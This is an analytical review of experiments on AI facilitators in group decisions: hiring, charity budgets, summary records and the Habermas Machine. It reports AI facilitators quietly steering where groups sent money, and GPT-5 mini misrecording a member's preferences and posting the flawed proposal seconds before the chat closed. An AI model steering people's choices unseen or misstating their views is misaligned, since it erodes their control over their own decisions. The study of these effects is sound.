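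Córdova, Chiang and colleagues reported the more encouraging result in November 2026. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, 138 groups of three each chose one of three candidates for a professorship. The members knew that the correct choice was the candidate with the most "exceptional" ratings across ten attributes. Candidate A had four, and B and C had three each.

Each member saw four public attributes and two private ones, and this information led each to favour a different candidate. A led by only one rating, so the group could establish that lead only by hearing all of A's strengths. One of them, that A was exceptional at collaborations, was on the sheet of the member who favoured C, who had to volunteer it even though it helped a rival candidate.

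The facilitator was GPT-5. Each time someone posted, it scored three moves from 0 to 100 for how much they would help: summarising the discussion, nudging a quiet member, or playing devil's advocate by arguing for a candidate the group was passing over. It sent a message only if the best move scored above 70. A third of the groups had a shared facilitator whose messages everyone saw, another third had a private facilitator for each member, and the rest had none.

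Without a facilitator, 15 of 46 groups (32.6%) voted unanimously for A. With either version, 26 of 46 did (56.5%).

GPT-5 did not have the candidates' ratings, so it could not have worked out the answer in advance. It had more information than an outsider would, though, because the prompt for the public version listed all ten attributes and named the member who held each private pair. It could therefore direct questions to the right member. Its instructions were to begin a summary with the number of attributes covered so far and then count each candidate's exceptional ratings. That count is close to a ranking for a group looking for the candidate with the most exceptional ratings. Here it is help with process because the members already had that rule, but the same summary would supply a rule to a hiring committee that hadn't agreed on one.

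### More agreement, about as often right

Facilitation also made groups more likely to agree on anyone at all. The odds ratios that Córdova and colleagues give for unanimity imply these numbers of groups:

| Final vote | No facilitator | Private facilitator | Public facilitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous for A | 15 | 26 | 26 |
| Unanimous for B or C | 8 | 11 | 12 |
| Split | 23 | 9 | 8 |

Many more groups were unanimous with a facilitator, and these groups were right about as often as unanimous groups without one. The share that were right was 65% without a facilitator, 70% with a private one and 68% with a public one.

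How much this matters depends on how the 23 split groups voted, which Córdova and colleagues don't report. If most of them had two votes for A, a simple majority vote would have hired A anyway, and the facilitator mainly won over the third member. In the facilitator's favour, most of the added agreement was correct, with 11 more groups agreeing on the right candidate and three or four more on a wrong one. If the AI had just pushed people to agree on somebody, more groups should have ended up with the wrong candidate.

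The paper also counts how many members of each group had, by the end, seen enough to prefer A under the rule, which helps separate sharing facts from using them. At least two members had done so in 18 of the 46 groups with no facilitator, 23 with the public facilitator and 13 with the private one. If groups with the public facilitator had turned this knowledge into votes at the same rate as groups with none, about 36% would have chosen A, barely above the 33% for groups with no facilitator and well short of the 56.5% that actually did.

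Most of the gain therefore came from how groups used the facts they had, and some of it came in groups that lacked the facts to justify choosing A. In 11 facilitated groups, no member had grounds to prefer A by the end, yet six of them voted for A unanimously, compared with one of eight such groups without a facilitator. Those six may have been lucky, or they may have followed the member who liked A from the start. The analysis is exploratory and covers very few groups, but the gain does not seem to come simply from AI helping people to pool information.

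### Why the two experiments disagree

Chance is unlikely to explain why the AI's effect differed between the two experiments. A rough calculation from the published results gives a 95% interval for the effect of −23 to +6 percentage points in the city experiment and +7 to +41 in the hiring one, with both facilitators combined. But the experiments differ in at least eight ways, and nobody has varied these one at a time.

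| | City choice | Hiring |
|---|---|---|
| Group size | Five | Three |
| Model | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
| When the AI posted | Every 90 seconds | When it judged a message useful |
| Devil's advocate | No | Yes |
| Members' first favourites | The same wrong city | Three different candidates, one of them right |
| Rule for the right answer | Not given | Given and tested beforehand |
| Pay | Flat | Bonus for a unanimous correct vote |
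| Success | A majority reported choosing Eldoron | All three voted for A |

Group size probably matters little. According to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, larger groups talk longer and spend more of that time on shared facts, but their decisions are not reliably worse or better. Groups with no help did about equally well in the two experiments (31% and 33%), although the experiments used different measures.

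The difference in models is harder to rule out as an explanation, because GPT-5 is much more capable than GPT-4o and no one has run both on the same task. But members rated GPT-4o above the human facilitators for drawing out information and summarising, which is the part people would expect to depend on the model, and the groups made their mistakes after that stage.

Timing may also explain the difference, since some members of the city groups complained that GPT-4o repeated itself, interrupted them and made them feel rushed. Message length doesn't explain it, because GPT-4o's messages averaged 79 words and GPT-5's were limited to 75.

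Some independent evidence supports using a devil's advocate. In an experiment described in *Uncovering hidden profiles*, human groups that used the technique made better decisions than groups that talked freely, though with more personal conflict. According to the same paper, the benefit may shrink when the profile is more strongly hidden, which is arguably the city groups' situation. There is less evidence for an AI in the role. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o post counterarguments in 12 groups of four. Members were more satisfied with the process and the outcome, but the researchers did not measure decision quality. In the hiring experiment, 76% of members saw a devil's advocate message in the public version and 56% in the private version, yet the success rates were identical. This is weak evidence against the devil's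 advocate as the main cause, because the two versions also differed in other ways.

The members' starting opinions look more important. In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006), 135 groups of three each chose among four job candidates. Groups whose members all began with the same wrong favourite hardly ever chose the right candidate. Groups that began with different favourites did better, even when all the favourites were wrong, and better still when one member already liked the right candidate. The city groups started with everyone favouring the same wrong option, while the hiring groups started with different favourites, including the right candidate.

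The rule also matters because a hiring group that had organised its facts could decide by counting them, while a city group still had to decide how much weight to give each one. Jarrett reports that groups do better on problems with a correct answer than on those that call for a shared judgement.

In the city experiment, 254 of 281 groups were already unanimous about what they had decided. On that measure of success, there was almost no room for improvement by a facilitator that works mainly by turning split groups into unanimous ones.

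The most likely explanation is therefore mainly the task and partly the measure. How much the better model contributed is unknown. The city result is the better guide for a committee whose members all arrive liking the same candidate. Many committees are like that, and they most need help. If a committee is openly divided and has agreed on how to score, the hiring result is a better guide. Neither experiment is much evidence about steering a group when no answer is right. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026) examines that situation with groups dividing money between charities.

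Neither experiment isolates the effect of the summaries. Nearly every member with a GPT-5 facilitator saw at least one summary, but Córdova and colleagues did not test a facilitator that only summarised. GPT-4o kept score and called on people in the same messages as its summaries. The summaries could account for all of the gain in the hiring groups or none of it.

The two GPT-5 versions did equally well on accuracy, but members preferred the public one on seven of eight questions. Some with a private facilitator disliked that it "had different responses for every group member". Their objection matters for authority as well as comfort. If GPT-5 misstates a candidate's rating in the group chat, the member who has that information can correct it, but a private message may be read only by someone who has no way of knowing it is wrong.

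### When the decision-maker sees only the record

Members of these groups had their own fact sheets and had read the whole chat. Many real decision-makers don't attend the discussions they rely on. A director who reads only a half-page summary of a meeting can't consider anything the summary leaves out.

*Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (Imel, Charradi and colleagues, 2026) studied which facts such a short record should keep, using only AI participants. Four agents stated their facts, a fixed rule or an AI summariser reduced the discussion to a record of limited length, and a separate run of the same model chose an option from the record alone.

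In one of their examples, a hospital is buying scanners and cares equally about price, electrical safety and repairs. The facts that bear on the two leading suppliers are these:

| Supplier | For | Against | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ostrava | Passed every leakage test in the last audit; reaches any ward within four hours; bid about 8% below the others | Failed a leakage test on one batch in its previous contract | +2 |
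| Hallum | Passed every electrical safety inspection; reached 90% of repair callouts within two hours | Took nine days to answer urgent callouts; raised invoices by 11% after the first year | 0 |

Ostrava should win. But suppose the record has room for only three lines, and they cover Hallum's inspections, Hallum's two-hour repairs and Ostrava's failed test. Hallum would then win easily. Imel and colleagues call such facts decoys, meaning true and relevant facts that favour a worse option.

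Their benchmark, CrossProfile, contains 60 decisions like this one. Each has five facts that support the best option, three decoys and four irrelevant facts. The wording stays fixed while the researchers vary which agents know each fact. For each of the three types, either all four agents know all the facts or only one agent knows each fact. This gives eight versions of each decision and 480 tasks in all.

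The table shows the percentage of correct decisions when the record could hold about 60% of the full material. The first number is for Qwen2.5-7B and the second for Llama-3.1-8B, both small models from 2024. Irrelevant facts are private in the last two columns.

| What the record keeps | All versions | Support private, decoys shared | Support shared, decoys private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts with the fewest holders first | 64 / 63 | 97 / 97 | 22 / 18 |
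| Relevant facts first | 73 / 75 | 74 / 77 | 67 / 78 |
| An AI-written summary | 72 / 59 | 56 / 51 | 91 / 71 |
| Facts at random | 65 / 63 | 54 / 62 | 76 / 72 |
| Everything, with no limit | 73 / 73 | 54 / 56 | 91 / 85 |

On average, keeping the rarest facts is no better than picking facts at random. It works almost perfectly in the classic hidden profile (the middle column of results), but it does very badly when the decoys are the private facts, such as one person's bad experience with a good supplier.

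The rule got 88% correct on an older benchmark, HiddenBench, but the shared facts there consistently favoured a wrong option, so any rule that discarded them would do well. DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and V4-Pro, which are much newer than the other two models, showed the same dependence on who held the decoys.

Among the limited records, those that keep the relevant facts do best on average, but in the classic case they do at least 20 points worse than those that keep the rarest facts. This is because decoys are relevant, so a relevance filter keeps them. Poor judgement of relevance doesn't explain the gap, which was 23 to 31 points, depending on the model, even when the researchers supplied perfect labels.

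The balance of the facts that survive in the record predicts the decision. When the record left the best option two points behind, the models chose it 10% to 14% of the time. They chose it 76% of the time when it led by two points, and 96% when it led by four or more. Once Imel and colleagues accounted for this balance, the selection rule that had produced it made no detectable difference.

To keep the right balance, whoever condenses the discussion needs to know which option the full set of facts favours, and working that out is most of the decision. Imel and colleagues note that a filter which kept only the supporting facts would be using the correct answer to select them. An accurate summary can still settle the choice by which facts it keeps, and a director who checks each line for truth will find nothing wrong.

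### Labels that show how many people said something

Even when the record contains every fact, as in the bottom row of the table, the models' accuracy falls to about 55% if the supporting facts are private and the decoys are shared. This happens even though the best option is two points ahead in every version.

Much of the error came from tags at the start of each line, which named the agents who had stated the fact. A shared fact had four tags and a private fact had one, and the deciding model gave more weight to facts with more tags. Removing the tags raised accuracy in the classic case by 14 points for Qwen, 13 for Llama and 24 for DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, which went from 73% to 97%. Shuffling the tags at random without changing the order of the lines helped the two small models almost as much, so line order did not cause the problem.

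Tags aren't always harmful. When the supporting facts were shared and the decoys were private, removing the tags made Qwen 11 points worse. The number of people who hold a fact is evidence for it if they found it out independently. If five residents each saw the same bus fail to turn up, their five reports are stronger evidence than one. In CrossProfile, the researchers gave every agent the same fact, as happens when everyone on a committee has read the same briefing paper. A reader who sees "four members raised this" in a record can't tell whether the members learned it independently or from the same source.

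### What carries over to people

The exact percentages should not be applied to human committees. The point about balance should still apply to them, because it depends only on the reader using the evidence on the page. A careful human reader with no other source would also pick Hallum from those three lines.

The labels have a human parallel, though not an exact one. Fiedler and colleagues had people listen alone to recorded descriptions of four possible flatmates, with no group and no private facts. Without repetition, listeners rated candidate D at about 60 out of 100 and candidate B at 46. When the researchers repeated some of B's merits and some of D's faults in slightly different words, B rose to 56 and D fell to 55. Warning listeners to ignore repetitions did not help, and those who were warned rated B at 60. The bias was about as strong in a second experiment, where the same speaker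 made all the repetitions, so listeners can't have been treating them as independent confirmation.

The only warning that worked was a blunter one, that the speakers had selfish reasons for repeating themselves. It reduced the bias in listeners' ratings by about two thirds, but they still remembered the repeated points better.

This is an argument for AI summaries that state each point once, since they remove the repetition that sways listeners. Adding the number of people who made each point may bring back some of that effect. No one has tested this on human readers of AI summaries, though the experiment would be easy to run.

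The finding about free discussion is the least certain to apply to human groups. When Imel and colleagues let the agents talk naturally on HiddenBench, instead of scripting them to state every fact, the choice of record no longer mattered. DeepSeek V4.1-Flash agents stated a private fact in full only 1.7% of the time. A decision-maker with the complete transcript was right in 22% to 34% of cases, depending on the model, which is worse than the same model with no record. People appear to share more. In the hiring experiment, groups without a facilitator mentioned an average of 1.7 of the right candidate's six private attributes, though the researchers used a looser standard for what counted as a mention.

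Still, that leaves more than four of the six unmentioned, and a summary can't restore facts that nobody stated. Imel and colleagues told the agents to state their evidence before recommending an option. With the full transcript, Llama's accuracy rose from 31% to 56%, while Qwen's barely changed. Members of a human committee could similarly write down what they know before anyone names a favourite, then give the AI those notes along with the discussion. They could check the summary against their notes before it goes to anyone who missed the discussion.

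## Splitting a charity budget: AI facilitators and the final allocation

In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, AI facilitation helped hiring groups find the right answer. There is no right answer when a group divides money between a women's fund and a rainforest campaign, so an outsider can tell whether a facilitator changed the decision but not whether the change was an improvement. Parisi, Thain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested AI facilitation on this kind of decision in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, using $7,200 of real donations. They presented the paper in June 2026 at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing.

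The 879 participants, a few of whom took part twice, worked in groups of three. Each group discussed nine charities over three rounds, three per round. In every round, the members divided a budget privately, chatted by text for five minutes, then privately divided the budget again. The average of their final allocations became the group's allocation. Members knew that groups with more agreement would have more weight in the real donation.

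Study 1, with 68 groups, compared three models as facilitators: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini. All three had the same short instruction to help the group agree on an exact split. Study 2, with 225 groups, used only Gemini 2.5 Flash and compared three conditions: a summarising facilitator, a principles-guided facilitator and no facilitator. The summarising facilitator restated members' views and pointed out contrasts. The principles-guided one watched for six problems, such as one member staying quiet or the group agreeing without giving reasons, and spoke only when it found one. Neither was allowed to introduce its own ideas. Each group went through all three conditions of its study in random order. The models in both studies were small, fast ones from 2025, run without extended reasoning.

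### How the researchers measured agreement

Parisi and colleagues scored agreement from 0 to 100 using Krippendorff's alpha, a standard measure of how closely several people's ratings match. With three members and three charities, their version of it simplifies to:

score = 100 × (1 − *W* / *T*)

*T* is the total spread of the nine allocations, calculated as the sum of their squared distances from 33.3%. *W* is the part of that spread due to members disagreeing about the same charity, so it uses distances from the group's average for each charity instead.

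One group with the summarising facilitator began like this (members had animal names):

| Member | Housing for orphans | Ocean protection | Rainforest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bear | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Dolphin | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Badger | 45% | 25% | 30% |

Here *W* is 683 and *T* is 700, which gives a score of 2. Just before time ran out, Bear proposed 30% for orphans, 45% for oceans and 25% for the rainforest. Dolphin agreed and Badger did not answer. The score rises to 100 if all three then enter Bear's split, but only to 33 if Badger keeps the original allocation. The main outcome of both studies was this rise in score from before the discussion to after it.

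The score understates agreement in groups that want to share the money almost equally. Three members who differ by a few points around a 60/20/20 split can score 97, while members with exactly the same differences around 34/33/33 score 2.

### Little change in agreement, some change in the money

The table shows the main results of Study 2.

| | No facilitator | Summarising | Principles-guided |
|---|---|---|---|
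| Average rise in agreement score | 28.9 | 31.8 | 26.4 |
| Change in share for the Global Fund for Women | – | −3.8 points | −5.5 points |
| Members' messages per round | 15.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Inequality in number of messages (variance) | 2.22 | 2.39 | 2.14 |
| AI's share of all words | 0% | 59% | 48% |
| "I felt heard and understood" (1 to 5) | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Satisfaction with the outcome (1 to 5) | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

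Neither facilitator significantly raised agreement. Agreement rose less on average with the principles-guided facilitator than with none, although Parisi and colleagues call the effects "consistently positive". Agreement also had little room to rise, since at least half of the discussions without a facilitator ended in complete agreement.

The facilitators changed where some of the money went. Groups gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less of the round's budget with the principles-guided facilitator than with none, and 3.8 points less with the summarising one. Groups with Gemini 2.5 Flash in Study 1 gave a larger share to the International Fund for Animal Welfare than groups of people alone did. This is weaker evidence, because Study 1 had no groups without a facilitator to serve as a randomised baseline.

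The sums were small. The women's fund received $712 from Study 2, about 34% of the budget in the rounds where groups discussed it. If the estimated shifts are right, the two facilitators together cost the fund roughly $65.

The researchers had planned to analyse agreement and preferences, but the analysis of individual charities was exploratory. Two facilitators and nine charities make 18 comparisons, so about one should pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. Both drops for the women's fund pass a much stricter threshold (p < 0.001), and chance would produce a result that extreme in fewer than 2% of studies with 18 comparisons. But the p-values may be too low. Members who have just agreed on a split enter nearly identical numbers, so three of them provide little more information than one. If the test counted them as three independent people, a p-value of 0.001 could really be as high as 0.06.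 The result is worth taking seriously, but somebody should repeat the study with the women's fund named in advance.

### How a facilitator without proposals can move money

Parisi and colleagues base their explanation on the transcripts, in which facilitators often repeated a split that one member had proposed. Repetition can make an unusual proposal the starting point from which everyone else adjusts. The shifts were larger for charities on which groups without AI varied more, which fits this explanation. The payment rule may also have contributed, because a member who wants the group to carry more weight has a reason to accept any split the others will accept, and the one the facilitator has just posted is the easiest to agree on.

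This explanation doesn't fully account for the biggest shift. It was mainly the summarising facilitator that repeated proposals, yet the women's fund lost at least as much with the principles-guided one. Repetition alone also can't explain why the fund lost money rather than gained it, since an unusual proposal can be for a higher or a lower amount.

Another transcript suggests how asking questions could have an effect. Three members began by giving the women's fund 60%, 45% and 40%. One of them then suggested going "equally", but with priority for women and the forest. The principles-guided facilitator called this "an interesting principle" and asked the others how they felt about it. They answered that women should come first, and then time ran out. The facilitator had drawn the group's attention back to the one suggestion that would have reduced the fund's share, without proposing anything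 itself. A single conversation can't explain an average, and this one may not have changed anybody's allocation.

The Study 1 facilitators had looser instructions and went further. In one group, Bear wanted to give 40% to each of two animal charities and 20% to orphans, while Alligator had given the orphans nothing but offered to change. Gemini 2.5 Flash restated both positions. Bear then said that 50% for each animal charity would be fine too, and Gemini proposed 50/50/0. Everyone accepted it with more than two minutes left. The group had settled on the most extreme split anyone had mentioned, although Gemini also asked whether anyone wanted to argue for a "smaller symbolic percentage" for the orphans.

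GPT-5 mini opened another discussion by offering three splits, labelled "equal", "urgent need" and "prevention & long-term", before any member had stated a view. One member replied with just the letter of an option. GPT-5 mini then averaged the members' numbers into a combined proposal, a rule nobody had chosen. A member called Swan gave a split in a confusing order and then clarified that the rainforest should get 20%, but GPT-5 mini still counted 40%. Its last combined proposal therefore gave the rainforest 21% and aid for Sudan 45%, when Swan's stated preferences implied 14% and 52%. It posted this four seconds before the chat closed, so nobody could correct it there, though members could still ignore it when they moved their own sliders.

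A better model would probably have read Swan's message correctly, but it might not steer the group any less, because even repeating an unusual proposal accurately puts it in front of everyone again.

### Whether a human facilitator would do the same

Any facilitator might shift a group's decision, and there is good evidence that human facilitators do. *The Role of Leaders in Democratic Deliberations* (Humphreys, Masters and Sandbu, 2006) examines a national consultation in São Tomé and Príncipe that assigned leaders to meetings at random. On many questions, who led a meeting accounted for more than a third of the variation in the groups' conclusions.

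*Who Moderates the Moderators?* (Spada and Vreeland, 2013) tested open persuasion by moderators with 107 Yale students, who discussed their own course requirements in small groups and then held a binding vote. In groups with neutral moderators, 17% voted for the less popular writing requirement. When the moderator read three short statements in its favour and nodded at the right moments, support rose by about 20 percentage points.

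Even a rule about taking turns affected that vote. In groups where every member had to speak once before anyone spoke twice, support for the less popular option was 17 points higher, whatever the moderator said. The effect did not recur in a second discussion, about exams, where almost nobody held the minority view to begin with. Still, it suggests that help with process alone can change an outcome. However, Spada and Vreeland also describe an experiment in which active and passive moderators, neither of whom gave their own views, left participants with much the same opinions.

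So a shift of 5.5 points is not large by human standards. But Parisi and colleagues had no human-facilitator condition, so their data can't show whether a person would have changed the women's fund's allocation less, more or in the other direction. They left it out because professional facilitators are expensive and rarely work in five-minute meetings, which is a fair reason if the practical choice is between AI and no facilitator.

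An AI facilitator may be more worrying than a human one even if its influence is smaller, because one model with one set of instructions could nudge thousands of groups the same way. Human facilitators have different habits and opinions, so some of their influence cancels out across many meetings. Both AI facilitators in Study 2 ran on the same model, and both lowered the allocation to the women's fund.

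On a more favourable reading, the facilitators improved the discussion and groups moved the money for better reasons. The principles-guided facilitator stepped in most often because a group was agreeing too early or without reasons, and people who have to justify a first instinct sometimes drop it. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) describes the same difficulty in interpreting changes of mind. Before any group discussion, 13.8% of people who reflected on a policy with an AI switched sides or moved to or from neutral, compared with 6.4% of a control group. The researchers acknowledge that these changes could come from genuine reflection or unwanted steering.

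The charity data give this reading little support. Members used words such as "because", "think" and "reason" about as often without a facilitator (2.80 per person) as with the summarising facilitator (2.79) or the principles-guided one (2.68). Counting words is a crude way to measure reasoning, and members could have given better reasons without giving more of them. But if the facilitators had greatly improved the exchange of reasons, what members wrote would probably show some sign of it.

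### Feeling included and being included

Participants significantly preferred having an AI facilitator to having none. In explaining their choice, those who chose the summarising facilitator mentioned its recaps 141 times and inclusivity 90 times. Those who chose the principles-guided one mentioned its questions 134 times and inclusivity 106 times. People who preferred no facilitator never mentioned inclusivity and mostly wrote that their group already agreed.

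The measurements show no such gain. Members sent slightly fewer messages with a facilitator, and the messages were spread no more evenly among them. Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion", but it appears only when people explain which facilitator they liked. When they rated each round right after it ended, they felt no more heard with AI than without it. The abstract also reports greater trust in the process with AI, but none of the survey questions printed in the paper is about that.

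Message counts can miss gains in inclusion, because a quiet member who is asked one good question may say the thing that matters while barely changing the count. In the city experiment, Alsobay and colleagues counted new facts instead, and found that GPT-4o drew more of them from the member who shared least, though not from the one who shared most. That is a measured gain in inclusion, but the charity groups had no private facts to draw out.

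In other studies, too, people's feelings about AI-assisted discussions differ from the measurements, and not always in the AI's favour. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) reports two experiments in which a bot left the balance of participation unchanged, although people in one of them felt they had less opportunity to take part. In *Opportunities and Barriers for AI Feedback on Meeting Inclusion in Socioorganizational Teams*, Houtti, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested an assistant based on GPT-4o-mini that talked privately with each member before a meeting and helped them set a goal, such as letting others speak. Members rated these meetings better on four of five measures. Speaking time also looked more even, but with only seven groups the difference could be chance. Houtti and colleagues warn of an "AI placebo effect", in which people rate a meeting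 higher because they know an AI is helping.

### Why satisfaction can't show who decided

Members set every slider themselves, so they kept formal authority throughout. They also kept most of the effective authority, since even the largest shift left the women's fund with around a third of the round's budget. The facilitator held a small share of the effective authority, but members could not have known this from their own experience. Each group discussed the women's fund only once, with or without AI, and never saw what it would have decided otherwise. The drop in the fund's allocation is visible only when about 75 groups are compared with about 75 others.

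Group members can honestly report being satisfied, heard and free to choose even when the facilitator has changed their group's allocation. Average satisfaction was 4.5 out of 5 in all three conditions, whether or not the women's fund had lost money. Caring about the result didn't protect people from this problem either, since participants who said the allocations mattered to them were less likely than others to prefer working without a facilitator.

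Research on individual chatbot users has similar findings. In *Verification Without Distrust* (2026), 153 users rated their satisfaction at 4.2 out of 5 and their sense of control at 3.3, and the two were only moderately correlated. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looked at real conversations with signs that the AI might be weakening the user's judgement or control. Users gave these a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than conversations in general.

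Organisers often rely on participants' ratings to judge a facilitator. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) cites surveys in which people rated discussions with an AI moderator as highly as those with a human one. Such surveys can show that people found a discussion worthwhile and would come back. To find out whether the facilitator affected the decision, an organiser has to run some groups without it, or with a different one, and compare the groups' decisions.

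Some organisers put a person between the AI and the group. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (2026) requires human involvement in most AI interventions during live discussions, but is less strict about using AI to analyse a discussion afterwards. A person checking GPT-5 mini's messages could have caught the mistake about the rainforest, but would probably have approved every message to the groups that gave the women's fund less, because each one was a polite question or a fair summary.

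## The Habermas Machine: AI drafts a group statement and members vote

In a Habermas Machine group, each member writes to the machine in private, and it returns a statement that all of them might accept, much as a human mediator shuttles between two sides that won't meet. The members never talk to each other, unlike those in the charity groups, who talked while an AI commented.

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), most of whom worked at Google DeepMind, tested the system on people in the UK in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, whom they credit with the idea that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will come to agree. Members write opinions, criticise drafts and vote. The machine writes the drafts and, less visibly, makes the first selection among them.

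### One round, step by step

A round took about 15 minutes and covered one question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Most groups had five members.

| Step | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Write an opinion in private, in five minutes (65 words on average) | Members |
| Draft 16 candidate group statements | Machine |
| Predict how each member would rank the 16 | Machine |
| Combine the predicted rankings with a voting rule and keep the winner | Machine |
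| Repeat the last three steps until there are four statements | Machine |
| Rate and rank the four; the same voting rule picks the winner | Members |
| Write a private critique of the winner | Members |
| Draft and select revised statements in the same way, using the critiques | Machine |
| Rate and rank the revised statements | Members |
| Choose between the initial winner and the revised winner | Members |

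The Habermas Machine uses two versions of Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model from 2022. The larger version writes the drafts, and Tessler and colleagues trained it on statements that earlier groups had rated highly. They trained the smaller version on earlier participants' rankings. It scores how much a member would agree with a draft, given that member's opinion. Sorting a member's scores for the drafts gives their predicted ranking.

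The voting rule is the Schulze method, which compares the drafts in pairs. Sixteen drafts from one model are bound to include near-copies. Under this method, adding a clone of a draft doesn't hurt that draft's chances, so the copies don't split the vote as the council's two bus options did.

### Three members and three statements

Suppose that Asha, Ben and Carla are discussing the voting age and the machine has written only three drafts. One supports votes at 16 in all elections, one supports votes at 16 in local elections only, and one would keep the age at 18. From the three opinions, the machine predicts these rankings:

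| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | All elections | Local only | Keep 18 |
| Ben | Keep 18 | Local only | All elections |
| Carla | Local only | All elections | Keep 18 |

Each draft has one first choice, so counting those gives a tie. In pairs, "local only" beats "all elections" 2 to 1, with Ben and Carla in favour, and beats "keep 18" 2 to 1, with Asha and Carla in favour. A draft that beats every other draft wins. (Sometimes the wins run in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. The Schulze method then compares chains of wins and judges each chain by its weakest link.)

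The machine predicts these rankings before anyone votes. Suppose Carla used her few sentences to explain why local elections would make a good trial, but would really rank "all elections" first. With her true ranking, "all elections" beats each of the others 2 to 1. The machine sends the wrong draft to the group because it swapped two places in one person's ranking. Carla can then vote for "all elections" only if a similar draft wins one of the other three predicted elections. Otherwise she has to ask for it in her critique.

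### What the experiments in the UK found

Tessler and colleagues collected their data in 2023. In all, 5,734 people took part, including those whose answers trained the models.

The comparison with human mediators used 75 groups of six, with one member of each chosen at random to mediate. These mediators had some training and could earn a generous bonus for each statement the group preferred, but they were not professionals. Members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. The machine wrote longer statements (126 words on average, against 105), but members still agreed with them more after an adjustment for length. A separate panel of 155 people found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no reliable difference in whether the machine's and humans' statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority view.

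The machine beat amateur mediators by a modest margin in 2023. It also took seconds while the mediators took minutes, and Tessler and colleagues consider this speed the more useful result. A newer model might widen the margin, though not automatically. When the researchers tried Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and newer model, with instructions but no special training, it did worse than the older model they had trained for the job.

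To see whether groups became less divided, the researchers asked members before and after the session whether they agreed with a position such as "taxes are too high". They scored each group by subtracting the percentage on the smaller side from the percentage on the larger side, so a group split 3 to 2 scores 20 and a group split 4 to 1 scores 60. Across three main experiments with 1,692 people, the score rose by about eight points on average. One member joining the majority in a 3 to 2 group adds 40 points, so the average rise is equivalent to one such switch in every five discussions. In one of the experiments, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

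The score did not change among 372 other people, who saw each other's opinions but no group statement. They read and rated the opinions but could not reply to each other, so the paper's summary overstates the interaction when it describes it as a direct exchange of views. The experiment therefore shows that a group statement has more effect than individual opinions alone, but it doesn't compare the machine with a conversation. The statement may also matter more than who wrote it, since opinions converged in a similar way in the rounds where the human mediator's statement won.

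Deliberation doesn't always bring opinions closer together. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) examines two large forums that had control groups. In the first, the spread of opinion on a typical question fell by 9.3% among people who deliberated and by 5.8% among those who didn't. On some questions in that forum, deliberation drove people further apart.

### A citizens' assembly whose majority changed

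Tessler and colleagues then ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to match the UK population. It met online for an hour a week over three weeks and discussed nine questions, without the expert evidence that such assemblies usually hear. Opinion moved in the same direction across groups on five of the questions.

| Position | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
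| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The evidence is strong for prisons and asylum and weaker for the other three. Views on Brexit did not move.

On asylum and national pride, the minority view became the majority view, so a vote after the assembly would have had the opposite result from a vote before it. The researchers ran no parallel assembly without the machine, so it is unclear whether the machine caused the change. Some people may have changed their minds just by spending 15 minutes on a question they had never thought through.

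The researchers tested whether the machine's statements influenced people's views. If they did, groups whose statements leaned more towards a position should have moved further towards it. The estimated link was positive but could easily be due to chance (p = 0.15). This is some evidence against a strong influence, but a test like this could miss a shift as small as the one in the charity experiment, where the women's fund lost only a few percentage points. The test also measures only which position a statement favours, so it would not detect an effect from what the statement emphasises.

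### Members vote on what the machine lets through

Members vote three times in each round, but only on statements the machine has already selected. It writes 64 drafts, predicts how members would rank them, and uses those predictions as votes to choose the four that go on the ballot. Members don't see the 60 discarded drafts or the rankings the machine predicted for them.

Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, contrast the Habermas Machine with older platforms such as Polis, where participants vote on one another's statements and software then looks for those that appeal to otherwise dissimilar people. The Habermas Machine looks for the same kind of agreement but infers the votes from a short text.

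*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, written by some of the machine's designers, credits the predicted election more than any other part of the system for the high ratings that groups gave its statements. Members keep formal authority over the wording, but in practice the machine mostly decides which wordings they can choose from.

There is a good case for this arrangement, because the machine is built to predict what the members themselves want and gives each of them equal weight. Human mediators also discard drafts, and nobody knows whose preferences they had in mind. Members of a Habermas Machine group can at least rank several statements and then criticise the winning one.

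But the defence holds only if the predictions are about equally accurate for everyone, and the designers acknowledge that they may not be. Language models may be less accurate about people who write in non-standard English, and some people struggle to put their views on paper. If the predictions are wrong about a member, that member loses influence at a stage that nobody in the group can see. The designers also did nothing to vary the drafts beyond preventing exact duplicates, so a position that appears in no draft can't win, however accurate the predictions are.

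As one remedy, the designers suggest showing members the predictions and letting them correct any mistakes. Carla could fix hers in seconds. Letting each member add a statement to the ballot would be even simpler, but the procedure they tested didn't allow this.

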